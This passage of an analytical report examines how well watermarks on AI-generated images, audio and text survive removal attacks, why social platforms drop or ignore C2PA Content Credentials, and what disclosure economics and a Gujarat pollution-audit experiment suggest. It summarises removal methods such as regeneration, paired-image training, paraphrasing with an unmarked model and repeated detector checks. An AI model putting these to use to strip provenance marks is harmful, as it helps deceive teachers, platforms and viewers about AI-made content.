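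These results make the theorem a less reliable guide to what happens in practice, but they don't show that watermarks are safe. A text can still be recognisable as a version of its original, as a close paraphrase is, long after the detector can no longer find the watermark. The experiments used models from early 2025 or before, and better models should be better at both editing and judging, as Zhang and colleagues predicted.

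### Images

Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible. They aim to make SynthID, Google's image watermark, "computationally infeasible at scale" for outsiders to remove. The dangers they list include regeneration, in which a second AI model redraws the picture and may lose the watermark, and attackers who can compare the same images with and without the watermark. Google can improve its detector at any time, but it can't strengthen the watermark in images that people have already downloaded.

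The competition "Erasing the Invisible", at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, showed how much it helps attackers to have pairs of images with and without the watermark. Participants had to remove watermarks without spoiling the pictures. The organisers scored them on how many images a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate still recognised, and on a combination of image-quality measures. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the winners trained a network on pairs for a watermark called StegaStamp. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an attack that removed the watermark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality, yet placed only fifth out of 65. Anybody can make pairs for StegaStamp because its software is public, whereas Google shares SynthID's image software only with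 its partners.

UnMarker, a tool from the University of Waterloo in Canada, does not need paired images. Urs Hengartner, one of its two creators, argues that because a watermark must be invisible and survive cropping, it has to be embedded in how brightness varies across the image. UnMarker looks for unusual patterns in that variation and distorts them. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says the tool worked more than half the time, including on SynthID, without knowledge of how the watermark was designed. The title overstates that result, since some watermarks survived. United Nations University says UnMarker takes under two minutes an image. *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, says UnMarker takes up to five minutes and noticeably reduces image quality.

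In April 2026 a developer published code that was supposed to weaken Google's SynthID watermark or add it to other images. Google replied that the tool could not remove the watermark reliably, according to AI Directory. That reply does not rule out the tool working some of the time.

The most direct 2026 test of SynthID is in *MarkNull*, which reports a "catastrophic failure" under advanced attacks, although the watermark withstood a simpler one. The test used only 20 images from Google's generator Imagen 3, and the researchers had to ask Gemini whether each image still had its watermark. Even if an attack had succeeded on all 20, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The result is good evidence that a skilled attacker can often remove SynthID, but it gives only a rough idea of the success rate.

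Less skilled attackers may be able to use ordinary image generators. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker with general-purpose models on images from 100 prompts, all carrying an academic watermark. The detector still found 18% of the watermarks after UnMarker was used with a 10% crop, and 56% after GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, was used. But ChatGPT's images now carry OpenAI's own marks, so a customer who used it to remove another vendor's watermark would probably just replace it with OpenAI's.

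*Disentangle and Drop* (2026) describes a single trained remover that works on seven families of watermark and needs only the marked image. A survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, had already found that many watermarks withstand basic distortions but not deliberate attacks.

Results for audio are also mixed. *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* (2026) tested ten audio watermarks against attacks that need no training. The attacks removed the fragile ones with little loss of quality, but watermarks embedded in the compressed representation that some audio software uses internally held up against most of them. A trained attack may do better. *KeyBound* (2026) proposes a new speech watermark and reports that a remover trained on marked and unmarked recordings cut the watermark's detection rate to 2% with no audible damage.

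### Text: light edits, paraphrase and translation

In SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks of Claude and Gemini, a word's score depends on the key and the four tokens before it, so a word keeps its score only if it and the four before it are all intact. Replacing 10% of the words at random leaves 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the signal, and the detector would need roughly 3 times as much text for the same confidence. Replacing 30% leaves about 17%, and the detector would need roughly 35 times as much text. Real edits tend to cluster in a few sentences, so an ordinary editor does less damage than random replacement.

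Detection rates also drop steeply in published tests. *ClockMark* (2026) presents a new watermark and tests it on 200-token passages with a 1% false-positive rate. The detector still found 96% of the passages after 30% of the tokens were randomly deleted, but only 70% after 30% were replaced. At 50%, it found 60% after deletion and 14% after replacement. The watermark's designers ran this test, and their watermark beat every rival they tried. OpenAI's textGrain appears more fragile, since the headline of Rijo's article gave its detection rate as 17% after 25% of the words change.

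A paraphrase changes most sentences but can leave phrases and word order in place. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three watermarks that a model adds when instructed to. The test measured how often a marked passage outscores an unmarked one, where 50% is chance. The figure was over 99% without an attack and between 80% and 87% after three successive paraphrases.

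If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a figure of 85% means that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate finds only about one marked passage in five. A teacher who needs to avoid false accusations would miss most of the paraphrased essays.

Better detection can partly offset the effect of rephrasing. In *TTMark* (2026), after an AI model rephrased 30% of each passage, a variant of SynthID-Text that looks at pairs of tokens detected 13 percentage points more of the marked passages than the standard version did.

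Translation should be the most damaging of the three, because every word changes. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that Google itself says translation can greatly reduce SynthID-Text's confidence. Translating text into another language and back may do less harm. The instruction-based watermarks lost at most 6.5 percentage points after translation into French and back, less than after a single paraphrase, perhaps because a careful translation stays close to the original. They lost much more when a model summarised the text and then expanded it again. These results may not apply to Claude's watermarks, which work differently.

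Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, but adds that it is then "arguable" whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated. The software engineer Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a fairly weak model without a watermark is good enough for paraphrasing. Removing the watermark is close to trivial for anyone who has such a model and doesn't mind different wording.

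A removable watermark can still catch a lot of careless use, because many people won't bother to remove it or won't know it is there. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. Anyone who knew about the trick could easily have avoided it, yet it exposed hundreds of violations by reviewers who presumably knew more about AI than most people.

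### The detector dilemma

If a vendor opens its detector to everyone, viewers can check content for themselves. But a customer can also keep editing and rechecking a file until the detector no longer detects the watermark.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that attempts at removal work 26% of the time on average. If each attempt has that chance and the attempts are independent, a customer without a detector has a 26% chance of picking a clean version. With ten checks, about Gemini's daily limit for images, the customer has a 95% chance (1 − 0.74^10) of finding at least one. Even if only 10% of attempts give a clean version of acceptable quality, the chance with ten checks is about 65%.

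Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, but a patient attacker can spread them over several days or accounts. Participants in "Erasing the Invisible" defeated StegaStamp even though they could submit images for scoring only five times a day. However, each submission scored a whole set of images. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) presents an attack of this kind on image watermarks and proposes a defence. Its watermark combines a long-term secret with single-use secrets, so that what an attacker learns from one query is less useful for the next.

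Huang and colleagues would instead have the vendor issue keys that detect the watermark only in content on certain topics. The chair of a conference's biology section could check only biology papers, and authors could check nothing. This limits the damage if a key leaks, but it doesn't stop the chair from helping a friend remove the watermark from a biology paper. Other research tries to make watermarks that anyone can verify without being able to forge them.

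A closed detector protects the watermark less than vendors sometimes imply. UnMarker and the remover that defeated KeyBound both work without a detector, and someone who has a text completely rewritten hardly needs to check the result. A closed detector mainly keeps customers uncertain. A student who has paraphrased an essay can't tell whether the school will still find the watermark, and may decide not to risk it. This uncertainty is useful for text, where partial edits often fail to remove the watermark. But a closed detector also prevents outsiders from checking whether the vendor marked the text at all.

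### Models that anyone can run

All of this assumes that the vendor runs the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people can run it on their own computers. Most text watermarks are added in the step that picks the next word, which is separate from the weights, so whoever runs the model can leave that step out. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that removal is worth studying only if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the marked one, since otherwise the attacker could use it to write a fresh text. The best open models are now only some months behind the leading closed ones, so for many tasks people can already do this.

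Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text however people run it. *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* (2025) reported that this did not harm a model's general abilities. *MarkTune* (2025) reported performance close to that of ordinary text watermarks and good resistance to edits and to changes in the model.

People who download a model usually change it. Some quantize it, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, or prune it, deleting the numbers that matter least. Others fine-tune it, training it further on their own material. The table shows how often detectors still found the watermark in the text of changed models. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tests a watermark introduced in *OpenStamp* (2026), and *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports on a watermark called OpenMark.

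| Watermark and model | Change to the model | Marked text detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 and Mistral | Quantizing, or pruning by 30% | 86–95% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 | Fine-tuning, 500 steps | 29% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral | Fine-tuning, 500 steps | 12% |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 | Fine-tuning, 300 steps | 54% |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 | Fine-tuning, 1,500 steps | 17% |

These watermarks survive compression but don't survive much further training, even when the user isn't trying to remove them. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that none of the watermarks it tested lasted in models fine-tuned on one subject, such as mathematics, and then used for that subject. Specializing a model in this way is also the most common reason to fine-tune it. The same watermarks looked more durable in tests on general text, because fine-tuning on one subject damages them less in text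 on other subjects.

A watermark in an open model's weights would mark the output of anyone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged. It can't be relied on after a company fine-tunes the model and sells the result, and that company may have commercial reasons to prefer unmarked output.

### The market for removal tools

Within about a week of Sora 2's launch, half a dozen websites were offering to remove its moving watermark, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. Its reporters tried three, and each removed the watermark cleanly within seconds. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable because similar tools had appeared within hours of earlier video generators' release. He and the security specialist Rachel Tobac still wanted vendors to keep labelling videos. Tobac called the watermark "the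 bare minimum" but warned it would not stop people who persistently try to deceive others.

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 set off a similar rush. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* reported that searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, and that one tool on GitHub had more than 14,000 bookmarks. According to CREATe, a copyright law research centre, the tool's developer, Guillaume Meyer, says its purpose is not to enable fraud.

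Most of these tools probably did little to Claude's text. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) found that many of them strip metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark consists of neither, so stripping them leaves it in place. Removing the watermark takes substantial rewriting, and Meyer admitted that the tool could not yet do this. SC Media also warned of a security risk, because people were installing software from strangers with no way to verify what it did.

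Customers of the Sora sites could see at once whether the logo was gone. With Claude's watermark, neither the seller nor the buyer can check, because neither has the detector. A useless tool can sell as well as a good one, and a student may not find out that it failed until the school, which can apply for access to the detector, checks the essay. An open detector would let buyers drop the useless tools and let developers test and improve the rest. For now, the closed detector probably protects Claude's text better against commercial removal tools than against a customer who has another model rewrite it.

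### The vendor's easier route

Google's SynthID has marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues. At two minutes each, processing them all with UnMarker would take one computer about 38,000 years, and some watermarks would survive. By that measure, Google has nearly met its goal of making removal infeasible at scale, at least against this tool. But Google itself could produce the next ten billion images without a watermark by skipping one step, with no loss of quality. It also has everything that outside attackers lack, including the key, the unrestricted detector and as many pairs of marked and unmarked images as it wants.

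Research on removal can help a vendor that would rather not mark its output. European law requires robust marks only as far as technically feasible, and a vendor could cite the impossibility theorem to argue that a weak watermark is the best anyone can do. That would misuse the theorem, which rules out a watermark that withstands every attacker but still allows some watermarks to be much better than others. The vendor can also point to the removal market and blame its users for any unmarked images that a journalist finds online.

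Removal tests start with marked content and measure how much of it a detector can still recognise. They don't measure how much of the vendor's output carries a mark. If a vendor marks 60% of its output, and detectors can still recognise 90% of that after users have edited it, they can recognise 54% of the vendor's total output. Raising the 90% to 99% with a better watermark would add about 5 percentage points, whereas marking 99% of the output with the old watermark would add about 35.

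## Content Credentials on social media platforms

Even a vendor that marks all its output depends on platforms to pass the marks on to viewers. By 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had promised to label AI content. Most planned to rely at least partly on Content Credentials, the signed C2PA metadata.

### How a Content Credential works

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that it had a Content Credential. The record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". A record like this works as follows:

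1. The vendor's software writes statements about the file. C2PA requires at least one, on whether the software created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. For a new file, another field gives the type of source, such as a camera or an AI model. The software gathers these statements into a claim.
2. The software calculates a hash of the video, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the hash in the claim, which ties the claim to this particular video.
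3. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a new one.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms whose key it is.
5. When a viewer opens the record, the checking software recalculates the hash and tests the signature. It also looks up whether the certificate authority is on C2PA's list of approved ones.

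Changing "AI model" to "camera" in the claim invalidates the signature, and altering the video means it no longer matches the hash. Someone can write a new record, but they can't sign it as OpenAI without OpenAI's key (Paquin, 2025). Honest editing software adds a second record containing a hash of the first, so the file's history forms a chain.

Deleting the whole record also deletes its hash and signature, so the file looks exactly like one that never had a record. C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of records.

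Content Credentials also depend on who approves the signers. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, points out that companies such as Adobe make the signing tools and also help decide which signers to trust. Katz, who works for a company that sells provenance technology, suggests that libraries and archives could take on some of these decisions.

### Recovering a lost record

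Checking software can use a watermark to recover a deleted record if the watermark contains an identifier and somebody has kept a copy of the record. The software reads the identifier from the pixels, looks it up in a database and retrieves the copy. A fingerprint can serve the same purpose. The US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, guidance from the National Security Agency and its foreign partners, calls this combination durable Content Credentials.

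A watermark has to carry more than the signal "AI made this." Giving each of ten billion images its own identifier takes at least 34 bits, because 33 bits allow only about 8.6 billion combinations. The extra bits also make the watermark harder to hide.

Someone also has to run the database. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends making the link between file and database optional, because the link could lead from a published photograph to an earlier record containing details the photographer has since removed. This is a sensible protection for photographers, but it also lets a vendor leave out the link and still follow C2PA's advice.

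### When the record and the watermark disagree

A Content Credential can be false even if its signature is valid. Suppose a designer makes an image in ChatGPT, takes a screenshot, opens the screenshot in an editing program and exports it with a new credential that presents it as human work. The new credential's signature is valid, but the watermark in the pixels still points to OpenAI.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced images whose metadata describes them as human-made but whose watermark identifies them as AI-generated. They call this contradiction an "Integrity Clash". It can go unnoticed because the metadata and the watermark are checked separately. A platform that read only the metadata would present such an image as human-made. The paper proposes running both checks together and tests this on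 3,500 images.

Checking both marks reveals the contradiction but may not explain it. The designer may have lied, or a photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, in which case both marks are right. Someone may have added the watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. The detector can also be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked a million signed, unwatermarked photographs would find about 1,000 false contradictions. Showing viewers both results would therefore be safer than letting one overrule the other. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* likewise calls for tools that show provenance in the feed and separate stronger signals from weaker ones.

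Sometimes the marks mislead without contradicting each other. Katz describes someone using a camera that signs its photographs to photograph a deepfake on a screen. The signature correctly records that the camera took the picture. The deepfake's watermark may not survive in the new photograph. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that Google's detector failed to flag a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

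Other criticism concerns the standard itself. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that C2PA's specifications do not meet their claimed security goals. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA records for now when the stakes are high. The research organisation RAND has also warned against overpromising the security benefits of provenance systems, according to the consultancy Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*.

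C2PA acknowledges in its own documents that anyone can delete a record, and Rubinlake notes that the specification avoids judging whether the information in a record is good or bad. *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces advice that C2PA published in July 2026 on how to state clearly whether content is synthetic. C2PA also runs a programme, described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, that checks whether products create, sign and read records correctly. These measures could reduce careless and incompatible records, but they don't answer Golaszewski and colleagues' criticism, because a product that correctly follows a flawed specification has the same flaw.

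### One video on eight platforms

Washington Post reporters posted their Sora video to eight platforms in October 2025, using the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to see. YouTube labeled the video "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

One video isn't enough to reliably estimate each platform's removal rate. But platforms handle uploads automatically, so eight losses out of eight are good evidence that removal was routine. Not every loss broke a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat seemed to have no ties to the standard.

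Google told the Post that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, said the industry "must continue evolving our approaches".

The reporters had checked the video before posting it, so they knew the platforms were responsible for the loss. The Post also reported that videos from Sora's API had no Content Credentials for platforms to preserve, a gap for which OpenAI was responsible.

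### Indicator's two audits

Indicator ran a larger test in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

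In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata, then described which vendors' content each platform had recognised.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's |
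| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's images |

LinkedIn's 67% probably means that it recognised two vendors out of three. If so, users could expect a label on every OpenAI image they post there but none on Meta images. LinkedIn would have scored 100% if the test had left out Meta's tools and 0% if it had used only those. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate what share of a platform's AI content is labelled, because that depends on which tools people use.

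Indicator reported that labeling also depended on the device used for the upload. A user could post the same image from a phone and a laptop and see a label on only one of the posts.

### Whose failure was it?

LinkedIn failed to recognise Meta's images because Meta apparently did not add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai. Meta had been on C2PA's steering committee since September 2024, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024).

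Meta wrote an older IPTC tag into the file instead of a C2PA record. The tag is an unsigned field that records the type of source, and anyone can change it without leaving a trace. LinkedIn could still have read it, as Pinterest did, so Meta and LinkedIn both contributed to the missing labels. IPTC recommends that vendors write both the tag and the C2PA record. This advice is sound because different platforms read different marks, though IPTC has an interest in promoting its own tag.

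Meta also has its own watermark, Content Seal, and opened a public detector for it in summer 2026. EBU Spotlight reports that in July, Reuters found the detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. A platform that checks only for C2PA records would miss Content Seal even if the watermark worked perfectly.

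The mismatch between Google and Pinterest is harder to blame on one side, because each company could reasonably say that it supported the standard. Pinterest read records, but its software could not interpret the more complex version that Google attached.

Instagram is mostly to blame for its poor result. Google and OpenAI had attached C2PA records, but Instagram apparently didn't check them. It did look for the IPTC tag, yet it labelled only some of the images from Meta's generator. Meta owns both the generator and the platform, so no other company is responsible for that gap.

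The improvement since October also had mixed causes. Indicator found that Google had become more consistent about adding C2PA records, which could have raised some platforms' scores without any change to their software. To assign responsibility, an auditor has to check the file when it leaves the generator, after the upload, and as it appears to viewers.

### Six thousand members and three billion labels

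The industry's own figures are more encouraging. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate body, gives the same number for its own membership in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. The 6,000 may therefore be a count of organisations that have joined a group, whether or not they have a working product.

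A company can join the coalition without adding records to its files, as meta.ai shows. Even when a company does add a record, a platform may discard it. YouTube disclosed that OpenAI's Sora video was synthetic but discarded its record, so viewers had to trust YouTube's disclosure.

A platform can also read a C2PA record without telling viewers about it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An ordinary viewer mainly needs a label, while a journalist checking the signature needs the record itself. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (June 2025) describes a two-week test of a browser extension that displays these records. It found the extension mostly useless because so few companies had fully implemented the standard.

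When TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) said that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. Nobody can tell whether that is a large share without knowing the total amount of AI content on TikTok. If the one-third labelling rate from Indicator's March audit applied to all of it, another 6 billion pieces would be unlabelled. The number could be much lower, because the audit used content made with other companies' tools and TikTok is better at recognising content made with its own. The 3 billion labels also came from a mix of Content Credentials, watermarks and labelling tools for creators, so the total doesn't show how often TikTok reads the Content Credentials in uploaded files.

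### Why platforms lose records or hide them

The simplest explanation for the loss of Content Credentials on social media is technical. Compressing an upload often discards its metadata, and even if the record stayed attached, its hash would no longer match the video. Rubinlake cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. File limits, moderation systems and older publishing software prevented the other six from doing so.

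Compression explains why a platform loses records if it does nothing to keep them. But the platform could read the record before compressing the file, then sign a new one for the compressed copy that refers back to the original. If file size is a problem, C2PA lets companies replace the embedded record with a link. Compression doesn't explain a missing label either, since a platform can show one without keeping any metadata.

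Privacy is a better reason to remove some records. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells an example from WITNESS about a filmmaker who wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the record might identify her. But the World Privacy Forum warns that a missing record can make content seem less trustworthy.

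Katz notes that most fields are optional and that people can redact sensitive ones or sign under a pseudonym. A platform could therefore keep "made with AI" and remove the filmmaker's name. Privacy is a weak explanation for what happened to the Post's video, because the details the Post reported from the video's record named only Sora and OpenAI.

C2PA is also difficult to implement, according to participants at a June 2026 workshop covered by Tech Policy Press. Google and OpenAI used conflicting versions of it, which supports the participants' view. But this difficulty does not appear to be the main obstacle, because smaller companies would then have done worst. Pinterest is far smaller than Meta, yet it tied for first place while Meta's Instagram came last.

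Platforms also earn money from the time people spend on them, and an AI label might make some viewers scroll past. TikTok lets users choose how much AI content they see, so a label can directly reduce a video's audience, which gives its creator a reason to avoid the label. Neither the Post nor Indicator measured viewing time, so their tests can't show that labels reduce the platforms' revenue.

The audits mostly found that platforms labelled content from their own AI tools but not from their rivals'. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool in October, and Instagram recognised only Meta's images in March. Platforms trying to protect their own tools might be expected to do the opposite. It seems more likely that each company started with the marks that were easiest for it to read. Hany Farid told Indicator that AI disclosure was "not the highest priority for platforms", which fits the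 results better than deliberate concealment does.

Engagement alone doesn't explain Meta's latest rules either. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026), published on December 2, 2026, reported that Facebook would limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026), published the same day, reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling their AI images and videos. Limiting reach could reduce viewing time on Facebook, but these rules also shift work to creators that Meta could partly do itself by reading the records in their files. Facebook needs some way to recognise unlabelled AI content to enforce its rule, and it could use the same method to add the label. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test of automatic tagging, which is closer to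 that approach.

### How to tell neglect from motive

Labels may be missing because a platform has neglected its software or because it wants to protect revenue, and the two causes should produce different patterns. If the platform has merely neglected its software, missing labels should depend on technical details such as the file format, upload device and generator. If it wants to protect revenue, labels should go missing more often on content that earns more, even when the files are technically identical.

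Outsiders could test whether a platform labels AI videos from popular accounts less often by posting matching videos through popular and obscure accounts. Suppose the platform labelled 50 of 100 videos from the obscure accounts and 30 of 100 from the popular ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The testers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as popular accounts using different upload software.

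The platform's own records would be more conclusive. Logs could show whether its software had read "AI-generated" in a file and then withheld the label. Many platforms also run experiments on design changes. If a platform found in an experiment that labels reduced viewing time and then made the labels smaller, that would be strong evidence of motive. Outsiders can't normally see the logs or the experiment results.

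Meta did not dispute Indicator's findings in October 2025, so it can't plausibly say that it didn't know about the problem. Five months later, Instagram was the only one of the five platforms that hadn't improved. That doesn't prove that Meta wanted the labels to be missing, since it may have had other priorities.

California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will provide another test of why platforms lose it. If a platform that has lost this data for years then starts preserving it, compression was probably never a serious obstacle, though the company may have needed time to build the software. If the platform preserves the data only for users in California, the company has the software and is choosing not to use it elsewhere.

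## Older disclosure rules: pollution audits, diesel emissions and paid posts

Regulators required disclosures long before AI marks existed. Factories have to report their pollution, carmakers have to show that their engines are clean, and people who advertise on social media have to say so. Each can gain by hiding this information, as a vendor can gain by leaving out a mark. Researchers and officials have measured how often they hide it, and one experiment tested a way to make reporting more honest.

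### Why silence should give a seller away

Economic theory gives some reason to think disclosure rules are unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if buyers treat silence as bad news, all but the worst sellers will disclose what they know, an outcome economists call unravelling.

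Grossman explained the idea with boxes of apples. Suppose five sellers have closed boxes worth €10, €20, €30, €40 and €50. Each seller knows what is in their own box, while buyers know the five values but not which box has which. Opening a box costs nothing.

1. If all the boxes stay closed, buyers pay the average value, €30, for any of them.
2. The sellers of the €40 and €50 boxes can get more by opening them, so they do.
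3. The three closed boxes are now worth €20 on average, so the seller of the €30 box opens it.
4. The last two are worth €15 on average, so the seller of the €20 box opens it.
5. Only the €10 box is still closed, and buyers correctly pay €10 for it.

The argument applies even when there is only one seller. If that seller states that a box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Where this reasoning works, a law that compels disclosure adds little to a law against lying.

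Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A reader could apply the same reasoning to a vendor's published detection rates. If the vendor gives figures only for essays and news articles, its watermark probably does worse on other kinds of text.

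### Why a missing mark is a different kind of silence

For many customers, "AI made this" is bad news. Unravelling would therefore have to start with people who have good news, such as photographers who took their own pictures. Most of them have no easy way to prove it, so a lot of unmarked content is human-made.

Milgrom's model rules this out by assuming that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the seller is holding something back. Without that assumption, unravelling can stop partway.

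Suppose there are five more boxes with the same five values, but nobody can open these, and buyers can't tell them from boxes that sellers choose to keep closed. The sellers of the €10 and €20 boxes that do open now keep them closed. The seven closed boxes are worth €180 in total, so buyers pay about €25.70 for each. The seller of the €30 box still opens it because it is worth more than that, but the sellers of the €10 and €20 boxes get more than their boxes are worth by hiding among sellers who can't open theirs.

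The same thing happens with pictures. Suppose a feed contains 600 genuine photographs and 400 unmarked AI images. If cameras have signed 10% of the photographs, the other 540 also have no mark, and a viewer who assumed that every unmarked picture was synthetic would be wrong 57% of the time. If cameras had signed 90%, the viewer would be wrong 13% of the time. California's rule for new cameras will help from 2028, but people will keep using their old ones.

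The theory also assumes that the person who notices the missing disclosure is the one who pays. A buyer who distrusts a closed box offers the seller less for it, but viewers don't pay the vendor whether or not they trust an unmarked video. The customer who made the video pays the vendor, and may have wanted the video unmarked.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act.

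Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

In the example with five boxes, suppose buyers would pay €22 for a closed box because they think some sellers haven't bothered to open theirs. The sellers of the €10 and €20 boxes then keep them closed, and buyers overpay by €7 on average.

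The need for feedback is a bad sign for AI marks. Someone who buys a box of apples soon finds out what is in it, but people scrolling through a feed rarely learn that an unmarked picture was synthetic, so they have few chances to become more sceptical. But a laboratory game leaves out a lot, including reputation and news coverage, which might make viewers warier than the players were.

These results mainly concern the first control point, whether to embed a mark. Viewers' suspicion is unlikely to lead vendors to add marks voluntarily. The fourth control point matters too, because viewers can't notice that a watermark is missing unless they can run the detector.

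For goods whose quality is hard to verify, Grossman also proposed a warranty against something buyers can observe. Suppose a car is worth €10,000 to its buyer if it runs and €4,000 if it breaks down. A warranty that pays €6,000 after a breakdown fully protects the buyer, who no longer needs to know how reliable the car is. Buyers can then reasonably suspect a seller who offers less. A vendor could likewise promise to compensate its business customers for every output that lacks the promised mark. This would work only for customers who want the marks and can check for them.

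### Factories that chose their own auditors

If silence doesn't expose the worst sellers, a regulator can require an outside audit. The result may depend on who hires the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and could have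 the water and electricity cut off at any plant that filed no report.

The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

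The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
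- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each visit independently had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who made up readings on ten visits would have an 89% chance of being rechecked at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

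### More honest reports, and somewhat less pollution

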